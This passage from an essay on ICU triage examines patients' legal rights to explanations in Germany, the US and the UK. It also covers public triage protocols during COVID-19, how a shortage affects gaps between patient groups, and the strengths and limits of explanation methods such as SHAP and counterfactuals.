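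Doctors challenged the law, arguing that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession. The court struck it down in September 2025 and published the ruling that November. It rejected the first claim but accepted the second, because the federal government had no power to regulate triage. It did not decide whether the rules themselves were acceptable. The ruling was retroactive, so the Library of Congress describes section 5c as never having had effect. The duty from 2021 remains, and the 16 states can pass their own rules. Two days after the ruling was published, Germany's federal and state disability commissioners urged the states, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), to agree on uniform rules immediately.

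Section 5c would not have given E a bed. If "probability of survival" means survival with treatment, the third bed would have gone to B instead of A, and a German hospital using the gain rule would have had trouble justifying its choice of A. If E has had kidney failure for twenty years, the 2021 ruling is more useful, because the Federal Constitutional Court extended its protection to chronic illnesses that cause considerable, long-term impairment. E's kidney failure could count only to the extent that it affected E's chance of surviving this illness.

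E's family would have a better chance of learning the reasons themselves through ordinary patient law. The German Civil Code lets patients inspect their medical file without undue delay, and close relatives can usually do so after a death. The records that section 5c required would have helped here, because a file is of little use if nobody wrote down why the third bed went to A.

### The United States

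American federal law gives E no general right to an explanation of a triage decision, but it does restrict the reasons a hospital may act on. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which covers nearly every hospital because nearly all receive federal money. The rule forbids hospitals to deny treatment because of stereotypes about disability, a judgment that a disabled patient would be a burden, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. It also bars measures that discount the value of extending someone's life because of disability. These limits apply to crisis standards of care, the official rules for rationing treatment when a disaster overwhelms normal capacity, whether the decision comes from a doctor, a score sheet or a model.

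The rule took effect in July 2024. Texas and 16 other states sued over it that September, mainly because of its position on gender dysphoria and its requirements for care outside institutions. A hospital should check the status of the lawsuit before relying on the rule's details.

E could not successfully challenge the gain rule just by showing that it favoured someone with better prospects, because an individual estimate of survival is not a stereotype. E would have a better case if the score had added points for a stable, long-standing kidney condition that did not reduce E's chance of surviving the present illness. A second federal rule from 2024, which covers paper tools as well as software, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use disability, race or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

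E's daughter would probably start with the medical record to find out whether any of this happened. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives patients and their legal representatives access to records used to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days. A legal representative can still request them after the patient dies. The records may contain E's score, but HIPAA does not require the hospital to write an explanation if it never recorded one.

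### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The main data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. The organisation must then give the person information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on health data. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account, but it does not bind them.

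These rules would not apply if E's doctor reviewed the decision properly, but clicking "approve" on every ranking would not count as a proper review. In either case, E could ask for the personal data used in the decision and should usually receive it within a month. If E died, E's personal representative, or someone with a legal claim arising from the death, could apply for E's health records under the Access to Health Records Act 1990.

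E's daughter might have a stronger argument under two cases that don't involve computers. In *Tracey* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that doctors must normally involve the patient before placing a do-not-resuscitate notice on a patient's file. In *Winspear* (2015), the High Court held that when a patient cannot take part, doctors should consult those caring for the patient if it is practicable and appropriate. Neither case was about rationing, and a hospital could say that a bed shortage leaves nothing to consult about. But both concerned withholding treatment that might prolong life, and in both the duty to consult arose while the patient was alive and the conversation could still affect what happened.

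## Publishing the rule before anyone is refused: lessons from COVID-19

Most of these legal rights become useful only after the hospital has refused a bed, when it is too late to change the rule for E. E's daughter may think that hospitals should not rank patients by gain, or that the score is unfair to people with kidney disease, but her objection could have helped E only if she had seen the rule months earlier. Many Americans had that chance. *COVID-19 and Biomedical Experts* cites a review that found 26 states had public guidelines for rationing ventilators in early 2020. Some of the people who stood to lose under such rules read them and objected.

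### Four conditions for legitimate rationing

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the best-known account of fair rationing, which they call accountability for reasonableness. Daniels had concluded that theories of justice are too general to settle real disputes about who gets treatment, so reasonable people will go on disagreeing. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains that the aim is therefore a process whose authority the people who lose out can accept, even if they would have decided differently. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) sets four conditions for this.

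| Condition | What it requires | What it would mean for E's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can see the grounds for the decision | The hospital publishes the gain rule and its reasons for choosing it |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that the people affected can agree are relevant | Chance of survival counts, and a patient's job does not |
| Revision and appeal | New evidence and arguments can change the decision | Kidney patients can challenge the score |
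| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold | A regulator can make the hospital change the rule |

The relevance condition is close to Scanlon's test. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* gives a version in which the reasons must satisfy "fair-minded" people, meaning people who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.

A hospital could meet all four conditions with the gain rule, ranking by urgency or a lottery, because fair-minded people can see the point of each. E's daughter might accept that the hospital followed a fair process and still think it made the wrong decision. Daniels and Sabin do put one limit on a rule's content, that it must not discriminate, and this limit mattered most in 2020.

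An organisation can also publish a great deal without meeting the publicity condition. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* (Bruni, Laupacis and colleagues, 2007) is a study of Ontario's programme for cutting waiting times, based on 25 documents and 28 interviews. The programme published waiting times by procedure and place on a website and posted its expert panels' reports within ten working days. But it did not reveal how or why it made its decisions. The panels loosely weighed eight unpublished factors, and there was no formal appeal. One interviewee thought the five areas chosen for extra money "came off the top of somebody's head".

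### What the states' rules said

For *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (2023), Ennis, Riggan and colleagues searched for the triage rules of all 50 US states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. In June 2023, 32 of the 52 had official, public, step-by-step procedures for rationing critical care. Hawaii and North Carolina had also published procedures but took them offline before the search ended.

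Twenty of the 32 procedures listed medical conditions that would count against a patient. Eleven excluded anyone with a listed condition, although five of those listed only conditions that kill almost at once, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to resuscitation. Eight gave people with a listed condition lower priority, and California used its list only to break ties. In 21 states, staff also had to estimate how long a patient would live after leaving hospital. The most common time frame was one year, but New Jersey and Pennsylvania used up to five. Montana and Oklahoma asked for ten-year forecasts for cancer patients, which Ennis and colleagues considered difficult "if not clinically impossible".

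The details varied so much that a patient could lose priority by crossing a state line. Oklahoma lowered priority for fairly mild heart failure, while New Mexico did so only for the most severe class. One sign of advanced dementia on the lists was "loss of ability to smile". A cut-off for cystic fibrosis seems to have come from survival figures for the 1970s and 1980s, long before today's treatments. 16 of the 20 lists also let staff count other conditions of similar severity, so a patient who didn't find their condition on the list could still lose priority.

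Some variation is defensible, since communities may reasonably want different rules. But Ennis and colleagues found that the states had published their rules with little indication of how they had chosen the conditions and cut-offs, and thought that most had written or adapted their plans too fast to consult anyone.

### What the complaints changed

Under Alabama's 2010 criteria for rationing ventilators, people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe brain injury "may be poor candidates for ventilator support" (quoted in *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities*). In March 2020 a disability advocacy group complained to the civil rights office of the US health department, HHS. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*, the office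 issued national guidance against such discrimination on 28 March, and Alabama withdrew the criteria on 8 April.

Other states followed. Pennsylvania had based patients' priority scores on their existing disabilities instead of assessing each patient individually. It dropped this in April, and the office closed the case without finding the state liable, as Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Reverses Guidance on Disability Care During Covid-19* reports. Tennessee revised its plan in June. This was the office's fourth settlement with a state, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020). By then, a coalition of disability groups had filed nearly a dozen complaints, according to DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020).

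These cases are the best evidence that publishing a rule protects people. The advocates could quote the sentence they objected to, a regulator could compare it with the law, and Alabama changed its policy within weeks. Publication also lets people object to what a rule omits. Caraccio and colleagues describe a complaint that New York's 2015 ventilator policy did not tell doctors to disregard disability. The complainants thought this omission would leave room for unconscious bias.

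But the Alabama criteria were ten years old before a complaint removed them, and that complaint came only during the pandemic. The complaints also fixed only part of the problem. Federal guidance in February 2022 advised states not to consider survival long after discharge, because it is hard to predict and may screen out disabled people. More than a year later, 21 states still considered survival after discharge in some form. One was Pennsylvania, which still used a five-year horizon three years after settling its complaint. Someone should review all of a public rule before the emergency, including on behalf of patients who have no organisation to do it for them.

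### Rationing that nobody declared

When a state formally declares crisis standards of care, the public learns that emergency rules now apply. Arizona did this in 2020 and Idaho in 2021. Doctors elsewhere seem to have rationed care without a declaration. *Ethical Dilemmas During and Beyond COVD-19*, a discussion published by ASPR TRACIE, the US government's information service on health emergencies, includes an example from Seattle. Laura Evans, an intensive care physician there, said that her region never entered crisis standards "by any definition", yet her hospital had to turn away transfers it would normally have taken. Matt Wynia, a physician and ethicist in Colorado, replied that some of those patients would do worse as a result, which made it crisis care whether or not anyone had declared it.

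Wynia added that most hospitals had written guidance for this situation but that many people did not know it existed. The discussion also included anecdotal evidence of "implicit triage" across the country, with staff withholding treatment because they expected shortages. Some families, particularly those of disabled patients, sued because they believed a hospital had denied their relative treatment. In *Inequitable care delivery toward COVID-19 positive people of color*, health workers described colleagues who skipped critical care for disabled patients because they thought those patients' lives were less worth living. A written American rule that openly said this in 2020 would have broken federal law, but doctors acting without a rule could do it unobserved.

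Emergencies also leave little time for appeals. John Hick, who led the discussion, pointed out that a hospital cannot run an appeals process while six patients in the emergency department wait for someone to decide who gets a ventilator. Objections to the rule itself therefore have to come before the emergency, so the rule has to be published early enough for people to raise them.

### What people accept once they know the facts

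The closest study of informed public opinion comes from Canada. For *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (2024), Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues brought together 20 people from Quebec and 27 from Ontario in 2022. A polling firm recruited them at random from its panel, excluding health care workers, and the organisers then selected for diversity. The participants spent a day learning about triage from eight experts and met again a week later to deliberate for half a day.

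They discussed a rule that both provinces had prepared but never used. Doctors would estimate each patient's risk of dying within 12 months. At the first level of shortage, intensive care would stop admitting people with a risk above 80 per cent. At the second level the limit would fall to 50 per cent, and at the third to 30 per cent. If E's 35 per cent chance of survival with a bed were a 12-month figure, E's risk of dying would be 65 per cent, so E would get a bed at the first level but not at the second. Because the limits do not depend on who else is waiting, a patient like E could work this out in advance.

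Farmer and Bouthillier (2025) report in *Denial as an ethical problem* that participants at first refused to discuss triage. They kept proposing more beds, more staff or shared machines, even though the organisers repeatedly told them there were none. One said, "We must do everything to save everyone without distinction." The discussion moved on only when the organisers described a particular patient arriving at a full hospital. After that, most participants supported ranking patients by their chance of survival, though a few never did.

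Farmer and Bouthillier call the early reaction denial. Some of it probably was, but it also raised a fair question about who had let the shortage happen. One Ontario participant said the government was "pretty much the reason we are having this discussion". A hospital that publishes a triage rule should expect to hear this objection first, and should also publish the steps it will take to find more beds before resorting to the rule.

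The participants who accepted the rule attached conditions. They wanted it to be simple, the same everywhere, public and in place before a crisis, preferably as law. They insisted that refused patients keep receiving other care and that families get support. Several rejected lotteries, and others would use one only when nothing else separated two patients. Participants disagreed about whether unvaccinated people should lose priority and whether pregnant women or Indigenous people should gain it. One Quebec participant suggested leaving the choice to AI, because a person would bring biases to it.

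This is encouraging for hospitals, but 47 people is a small group, and Bouthillier and colleagues don't report how many held each view. James Downar, who co-wrote the study, had helped develop Ontario's framework. The participants also knew that they were not about to need a bed.

*Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation* (Buhr, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey with a much larger sample, in which people responded without any teaching. Between May and September 2020, 1,067 laypeople and 478 health workers rated statements about rationing policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree).

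| Statement | Laypeople | Health workers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy should save the most lives | 9.04 | 8.76 |
| The policy should be public | 8.42 | 8.09 |
| I would consider the policy when choosing a hospital | 7.71 | 7.41 |
| Patients should help develop the policy | 7.10 | 6.74 |
| Staff should take life support from people less likely to survive and give it to people more likely to | 5.40 | 6.41 |

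Laypeople were about evenly split on taking life support away from someone already on it, while health workers leaned in favour. A hospital that plans to do this should say so prominently, since people who support saving the most lives may not realise that this could mean removing a relative's ventilator. Laypeople said they would feel more at ease if their own clinician explained the policy (9.06), but health workers felt only moderately comfortable doing so (6.64).

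The sample was far from typical, since the survey spread through social media and partner organisations and 86 per cent of respondents had a university degree. Black and Hispanic respondents agreed less with the University of California's policy than others did, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. The averages hide this difference, which matters for anyone publishing a rule. Black and Hispanic respondents also had more reason to expect that a score like SOFA would count against them.

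Shorting, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations for a Resource Allocation Framework for Intensive Care Units*, set out to learn what disadvantaged groups in Canada thought. They interviewed 23 people in 2023, mostly in focus groups. The participants came from government, health care, education and charities, and many spoke on behalf of the groups their organisations served. Only seven identified as people of colour or as members of a disadvantaged group themselves. (The abstract gives this figure as 15, which is the number who answered no.)

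The interviews were about how hospitals avoided triage, for example by cancelling operations or moving patients to distant hospitals with free beds. Participants thought these measures hurt disadvantaged people most. Hospitals had no standard or transparent way of choosing whom to move, and often did not consult families. One participant said that marginalised patients were the ones transferred, while more privileged patients stayed near home because their families knew how to argue for it. Moving patients probably saved lives, but it also gave some people worse care so that others could have a bed, and there was no rule that those who lost out could read. Participants asked for consultation with patients and community advocates, and for honesty with the public about what the health system could not do.

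### Panic and gaming

Some hospital staff worry that publishing a triage rule will frighten patients. In 2020 several American hospitals put their rules in patients' admission packets. In *Making Critical Care Triage Policies Transparent to Patients, Community* (2020), Kathleen Akgün, an intensive care doctor in Connecticut, said that her hospital was looking for a way to inform the public "without causing alarm". The philosopher Paul Menzel said in the same article that hiding the rules would be wrong, but that a hospital could give people too much information too soon.

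This is a good reason not to hand someone a rationing policy as they are being admitted to hospital, but not a good reason to keep the policy off the hospital's website or out of public meetings when there is no crisis. The Canadian participants reacted to the subject with more disbelief than alarm, and a concrete case helped them take it seriously. A hospital could help the public in the same way by publishing examples of how its policy would apply to particular patients.

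The other worry is that people will game the rule. Some respondents to the California survey feared that patients with money and connections would look up each hospital's policy and pick the one that favoured them. The high score for considering the policy when choosing a hospital suggests that many people would try. But secrecy would not stop this, because well-connected patients can ask a doctor they know. It would be better to use the same rule everywhere, as the Canadian participants suggested, so that patients gain nothing by choosing one hospital over another.

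Patients might also game the inputs. In intensive care, publishing how many points a blood test result carries does little harm, because patients cannot easily fake one. The risk is greater for an ambulance service, since callers who know which words bring an ambulance can use them. The service could reasonably withhold the exact prompts but publish what its software is meant to predict, which kinds of callers it sends elsewhere, and how often.

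### What to publish about an AI rule

The Quebec participant who wanted to leave the choice to a machine would still have had to decide what it should predict, which is called the target variable. A hospital should publish this first. Ranking patients by their chance of surviving to discharge, for one year or for five years can put different patients last, and the American states disagreed about which measure to use. A hospital that follows the gain rule must also disclose how it estimates survival without a bed, because a SOFA score does not provide that estimate.

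A general word such as "risk" does not tell people enough about what a score measures. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) describes a risk score for families known to a child welfare agency in Toronto. A language model reads the agency's case notes, and the score is the share of notes that do not record progress towards the family's goals. Most people would assume that it measures danger to a child. Scoring the notes this way may be a sensible way to find families who need more attention, but a family whose notes are thin or badly written could object to it. If the family heard only the word "risk", it would not know that it had reason to object.

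The hospital should next publish the weights, meaning how much each fact about a patient counts. For SOFA this is a one-page table of points. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of facts in ways no table can show, but the hospital can still list them, show which ones affect the estimates most, and test the effect of particular ones, such as long-standing kidney failure. It should also say when staff may depart from the ranking.

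Few patients could tell from the weights how they would fare, so the third item is a simulation. The hospital runs the rule on the records of past patients, at several levels of shortage, to see how many patients, and which ones, would have gone without a bed. According to ASPR TRACIE, a network of hospitals around Seattle did something similar during the pandemic, giving trial triage teams the anonymous records of COVID-19 patients to see whether different teams would make the same choices. A simulation cannot show how many of the refused patients would have died, because most of them actually got a bed.

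### Why the gap between groups depends on the shortage

Moon and colleagues show mathematically why a simulation at only one level of shortage can mislead people. Suppose that the average priority of two groups under a rule differs by Δ standard deviations, and that priority follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. For each person, the model has only a score that mixes their priority with random noise. The score's accuracy, ρ, runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise), so the average scores of the two groups differ by ρ × Δ. Everyone who scores above a threshold t gets the resource, and a worse shortage means a higher threshold.

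Moon and colleagues then take the favoured group's chance of being above the threshold and divide it by the other group's chance. Far out in the tail of a bell curve, numbers fall off more and more steeply, so the same shift between two curves makes a bigger proportional difference there than in the middle. When the threshold is high, the ratio D is roughly proportional to an exponential:

D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

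The three quantities multiply, so if any of them is zero, the exponential stays at 1, and an increase in one matters more when the other two are large. The table shows exact results for two groups of equal size with a gap of half a standard deviation, which Moon and colleagues used in their simulation.

| Share of people served | Favoured group's chance | Other group's chance | Ratio | Ratio if accuracy is 0.5 |
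|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.5% | 50.4% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 26.8% | 13.2% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They built a model to predict death from breast cancer for about 135,000 American patients and assumed that the highest-risk patients would get priority. When there was room for 5 per cent, the model selected 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of white patients. Among 583 Toronto families, the figures were 9.1 per cent for those in the inner city and 3.2 per cent for those further out. Black patients were favoured in the American data because their predicted risk was higher. In an intensive care unit that prefers patients with a good prognosis, a similar difference in predicted risk would put them last.

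The ratio grows exponentially with the threshold, but the threshold rises slowly as places run out, so the effect is usually milder than "exponential" suggests. Cutting the share served from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the threshold from about 2.2 to 2.9, and the ratio from 2.9 to 3.9. But the difference between the groups shrinks from 19 percentage points when 60 per cent are served to about one point when 1 per cent are, because nearly everyone in both groups then goes without.

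Whether the difference between two groups' chances matters more than the ratio is partly a moral question. Moon and Guha (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that officials look at the difference, while the people waiting feel the ratio. In their example, a city has housing for 5 per cent of the people in its shelters and serves families before single adults. Refugees, who are more often in families, have a 5.5 per cent chance of housing, and other people have a 4.4 per cent chance. An official sees a gap of about one percentage point, while a person who is not a refugee sees that refugees' chances are about a quarter higher. But the difference measures how many people the gap affects, and it is largest when the shortage is moderate. E's hospital, with beds for three patients in five, is in that range. A hospital should publish both the difference and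 the ratio.

Moon and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy by adding random noise to existing scores, not by comparing a poor model with a good one. Adding noise is bound to bring two groups closer together because it makes the ranking more like a lottery. Their result shows that a hospital cannot count on a more precise model to narrow a real difference between groups, but not that every improvement widens the gap. Shorting and colleagues cite evidence that some triage tools underestimated how likely Black patients were to survive. Correcting that error would make the tools more accurate and also narrow the gap.

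Before a hospital warns a group, it has to find out how much of the gap comes from error. If kidney patients survive more often than the model predicts, the hospital should fix the model. If kidney patients do gain less from a bed, a more accurate model will not help them and may make things worse, so they would have to argue against the rule itself or for something that softens it. Moon and colleagues suggest putting patients into broad bands and drawing lots within each band. In the shelter example, giving families and single adults fixed shares of the housing cut the refugees' advantage from 26 per cent to 13. In intensive care, either change would probably lead to some additional deaths, and the hospital should publish an estimate of how many.

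The hospital's notice might read as follows, with invented figures: "If we run out of intensive care beds, we will give them to the patients whose chance of leaving hospital alive would rise most with a bed. A computer model makes the estimates and a doctor checks them. We tested this rule on data from last winter's patients. If we had had beds for six in ten of them, 62 per cent of people without long-standing kidney disease would have got one, and 42 per cent of people with it. With beds for two in ten, the figures would have been 21 and 9 per cent. We checked the model's estimates for kidney patients and found that they were not too low. We will repeat these tests whenever we change the model. The rule takes effect in six months, and we are asking for objections until then."

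Someone in E's position who read this would learn that the rule was likely to count against them, and by how much. They could ask an independent statistician to check the figures, propose a lottery among patients with similar estimates, or complain to a regulator, all while the hospital still had beds.

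## Choosing the kind of reason to give

Even after publishing its rule, the hospital has to decide what to say on the night. E's daughter may have read the notice months ago and still want to know why her parent did not get a bed. The model combines hundreds of facts from E's record, and no doctor can tell by looking at it how it reached 35 and 3 per cent. But the hospital can still offer her at least five kinds of reason.

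| Kind of reason | What the hospital could say to E | What it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential facts | "Your kidney failure and your age did most to lower your estimated gain from a bed." | Which facts about E affected the estimate | The other patients, the rule, and whether those facts should count |
| Counterfactual | "If your kidneys had been working normally, you would have got a bed." | What would have changed the result | Why kidneys matter, and anything E can do about it |
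| Comparison | "The last bed went to someone who stood to gain 35 points from it, and you stood to gain 32." | Why somebody else got the bed | Why the hospital ranks by gain, and whether the figures are right |
| The rule and how it applied | "We give beds to those who would gain most, you came fourth, and we had three beds." | Which principle decided the matter | How the model reached E's estimate |
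| Track record | "We checked this model on thousands of earlier patients, and its survival estimates were about right on average." | Whether the estimates deserve trust in general | Whether the estimate for E was right |

A track record is also hard to establish. The hospital can compare the model's forecasts with what happened to patients who got beds, but few comparable patients went without one. There is therefore much less evidence for E's forecast of 3 per cent without a bed than for the forecast of 35 per cent with one.

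### Lists of influential facts

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, can produce a list of influential facts for almost any model. LIME makes many copies of E's record with small changes, such as a higher age or a better oxygen level, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits the results with a simple formula in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and reports those amounts. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare this to laying a straight line against a curve, where the line can fit well at one point but not everywhere. The amounts that fit E may not fit A, so E's list cannot explain why A came out ahead.

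SHAP is based on a method for sharing costs. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs $20. If Alice books first, the fare is $10 and Bob adds another $10. If Bob books first, the fare is $15 and Alice adds $5. Averaging each person's amounts across the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50.

SHAP treats the facts in E's record like the passengers. Suppose the average patient would gain 38 points from a bed, E would gain 32, and kidney failure and age account for the whole difference. If kidney failure goes into the calculation first, it takes off 5 points and age takes off 1. If age goes in first, each takes off 3. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes 4 points to kidney failure and 2 to age. With hundreds of facts, there are too many orders to try, so in practice SHAP approximates the average.

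A list like this could alert E's daughter to a mistake, for instance if it included a stroke that E never had, but it is weak evidence that the estimate is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that when a LIME list conflicts with common sense, and common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate for some patient similar to E, who need not be E. Even that conclusion requires the simple formula to fit well enough, and most models are inaccurate for somebody.

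Common sense is a poor guide to the gain rule. Patient B is much healthier than A and would gain less from a bed, so a list in which healthy lungs count against a patient may be correct.

### What E would have had to change

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the person to get another result. Software usually finds one by searching for the smallest change to the person's record that would reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives a typical example, a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. This explanation gives the applicant a target without requiring the bank to reveal how its model works.

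Huang and Grote call this recourse, meaning guidance on how to get a better decision next time. Recourse requires a next time and something the person can change, and E may have neither. A rejected job applicant can't act on being told that being three years younger would have led to an interview, and most facts that matter in intensive care are like that. E can't become younger or less ill by tomorrow. A counterfactual about smoking or weight would be worse, because it would add blame to the refusal. Some counterfactuals don't describe a possible patient, because the software often changes one fact without changing the others that depend on it. If E's kidneys had been healthy, much of E's blood chemistry would have been different too.

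One counterfactual does suit E, which is that E would have been the next patient admitted if there had been a fourth bed. Software that alters only E's record would never find it. The hospital should tell E this, because it correctly identifies the shortage as the cause. E's daughter may then ask who let the shortage happen, as the Ontario participants did, and she deserves an answer to that too.

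Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. For that purpose, the facts that matter are those people cannot change, such as race or disability. Suppose that deleting a note about a learning disability from E's record, and changing nothing else, would have given E the bed. Huang and Grote would treat that as grounds for demanding a review.

It might not be enough to overturn the decision. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. Behm needed to show that a better test score would have got him an interview, and also that his illness had lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. E would similarly have to show that kidney disease was irrelevant, which may well be false.

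Many counterfactuals are true at once, so a hospital could choose one that protects itself. For example, it could tell E about the kidneys but not the learning disability. Checking one forbidden fact at a time would not be enough either, since a model could treat white men differently without treating all white people or all men differently. Ten forbidden facts make 1,023 combinations to check.

Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. With unlimited questions, someone could reconstruct the model or work out other people's private data. This approach would suit a disability group testing a hospital's model before the winter better than it would suit E's daughter, who has little time and may not know what to ask. The proposal also assumes that the model alone decides. Where a doctor approves the ranking,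 E's daughter would also need to know what the doctor thought of it.

### Evidence that an estimate is wrong

The quickest way to find an error in E's data is to show the data to E's daughter. Freiesleben and colleagues list incorrect facts as one of three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. If the laboratory put another patient's blood test in E's record, and the correct result would move E ahead of A, the hospital has broken its own rule.

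Their second kind is a relevant fact that the model did not use. In Huang and Grote's medical example, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun will suffer from chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the model may be wrong about him even if it is right about most vegans. Spotting this takes medical knowledge, so E's daughter would need a doctor's help to make a similar argument.

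The other kind is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the hospital could train 100 versions with about the same overall accuracy. Suppose 60 of them rank A above E and 40 rank E above A. Whichever ranking the evidence supports, at least 40 of the versions are wrong, so a hospital that trained just one of them had at least a 40 per cent chance of getting this comparison wrong.

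This would be more useful to E than a list of influential facts, because it bears directly on whether E should have had the bed. A 60–40 split would also be a good argument for deciding who gets the bed by tossing a coin.

### How much to reveal about patient A

E's daughter will probably want to know why somebody else got the bed. The hospital can only answer her directly by comparing E with A, and the more detail it gives, the more it reveals about A.

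"Someone with more to gain got the last bed" reveals almost nothing about A. The figure of 35 points doesn't show how ill A is either, because a rise from 5 to 40 per cent is the same gain as a rise from 60 to 95. Giving both of A's estimates, 55 per cent with the bed and 20 per cent without, would disclose that A will probably die without it. If the hospital added A's age and diagnosis, a family who had sat beside A's family in the waiting room could probably work out who A was. Freiesleben and colleagues say that the most similar real person who got a different decision would be a reasonable alternative to an invented counterfactual, but they also warn about privacy.

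The hospital should normally disclose only the three-point gap, because the gain rule requires nothing more. On a very small ward it could give a range instead: "Over the past week, the last person admitted each night stood to gain between 31 and 38 points." This hides A among several patients. E would also learn from it the painful fact that 32 points would have been enough on another night. Protecting A's privacy means E's daughter can't check the comparison herself, so someone independent of the ward needs to see both records.

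### Reasons that caused the decision and reasons that support it

Even with a perfect account of the model's calculations, E's daughter would not know whether the decision was right. Babic and colleagues argue that people most need to know whether a decision was right, and that researchers working on explaining AI have pursued the wrong kind of reason.

They distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anybody. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne infection and donates blood because the service will test it. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) similarly divides explainability into descriptive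 and normative kinds, which roughly match explanation and justification.

On this view, LIME and SHAP fail because they only approximate the motivating reason they are meant to give, and because nothing in either method picks out the reasons that matter morally. Babic and colleagues imagine Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of other patients. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race or religion.

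They add that understanding something is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors still don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but people trust it because it has passed extensive tests. Everyone could understand an organ-allocation formula that was fair except for a penalty on patients who drive red sports cars, but nobody would trust it. They also compare justification to an appeal, in which the court judges whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover what the judge was really thinking.

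The comparison with an appeal court helps a hospital less than it seems to, because an appeal court usually accepts the facts that the trial court found and looks for errors of law. In E's case the main "fact" is the model's estimate of 32 points, which may be what E disputes. Babic and colleagues accept that a judge's hidden motive would matter if the judge had taken a bribe. A model that marked patients down for their race would be a similar exception. If a justification for Tom includes the claim that race played no part, somebody has to find out which factors affected the decision.

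### The Chemo case

Defenders of justification have their own medical case, called Chemo. Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably take away his appetite and cause mouth ulcers. He comes from a culture centred on food, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating with his community. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy because most patients would accept these side effects. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group.

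If Dave learned only that his ethnicity had influenced the recommendation, he might reject it as discrimination and choose a treatment he would regret. He needs to hear that chemotherapy would take away what he values most. A second AI system could give him that reason by building an argument for the first system's recommendation, even if the first system had reached it by different reasoning.

This account of Dave's case is convincing because he can test the argument against his own values. That is the standard in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024), which holds that a medical decision is justifiable to patients only if it fits their values and they can see that it does. The standard suits a choice between treatments for one patient, but it cannot be the test for rationing. If E wants to live, no refusal will fit E's preferences.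 E is refused because someone else stood to gain more, and E cannot check that by reflecting on what matters in life, because the hospital holds the evidence.

Writing the argument after the decision creates a further problem in triage, because there is usually a respectable argument for either patient. If A gets the bed, the stated reason can be that A had more to gain, and if E gets it, that E would almost certainly have died without it. Both arguments are good, but neither shows that the hospital follows a consistent rule. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justifications at all because, they argue, facts alone cannot settle which moral principle to adopt. A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing its rule beforehand, so that the writer, human or machine, has only one principle to apply. Where EU privacy law covers the decision, an argument unconnected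 to the real calculation would also fail to meet the duty to explain what the hospital "actually applied".

### Good reasons from a biased model

The main objection to relying on good reasons is that they can conceal bad ones. In a case called Bank Loan, a bank's AI system rejects Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680. The stated reason is that his score is below 720, but similar white applicants face a threshold of about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one file at a time finds a sensible reason in each and approves every decision.

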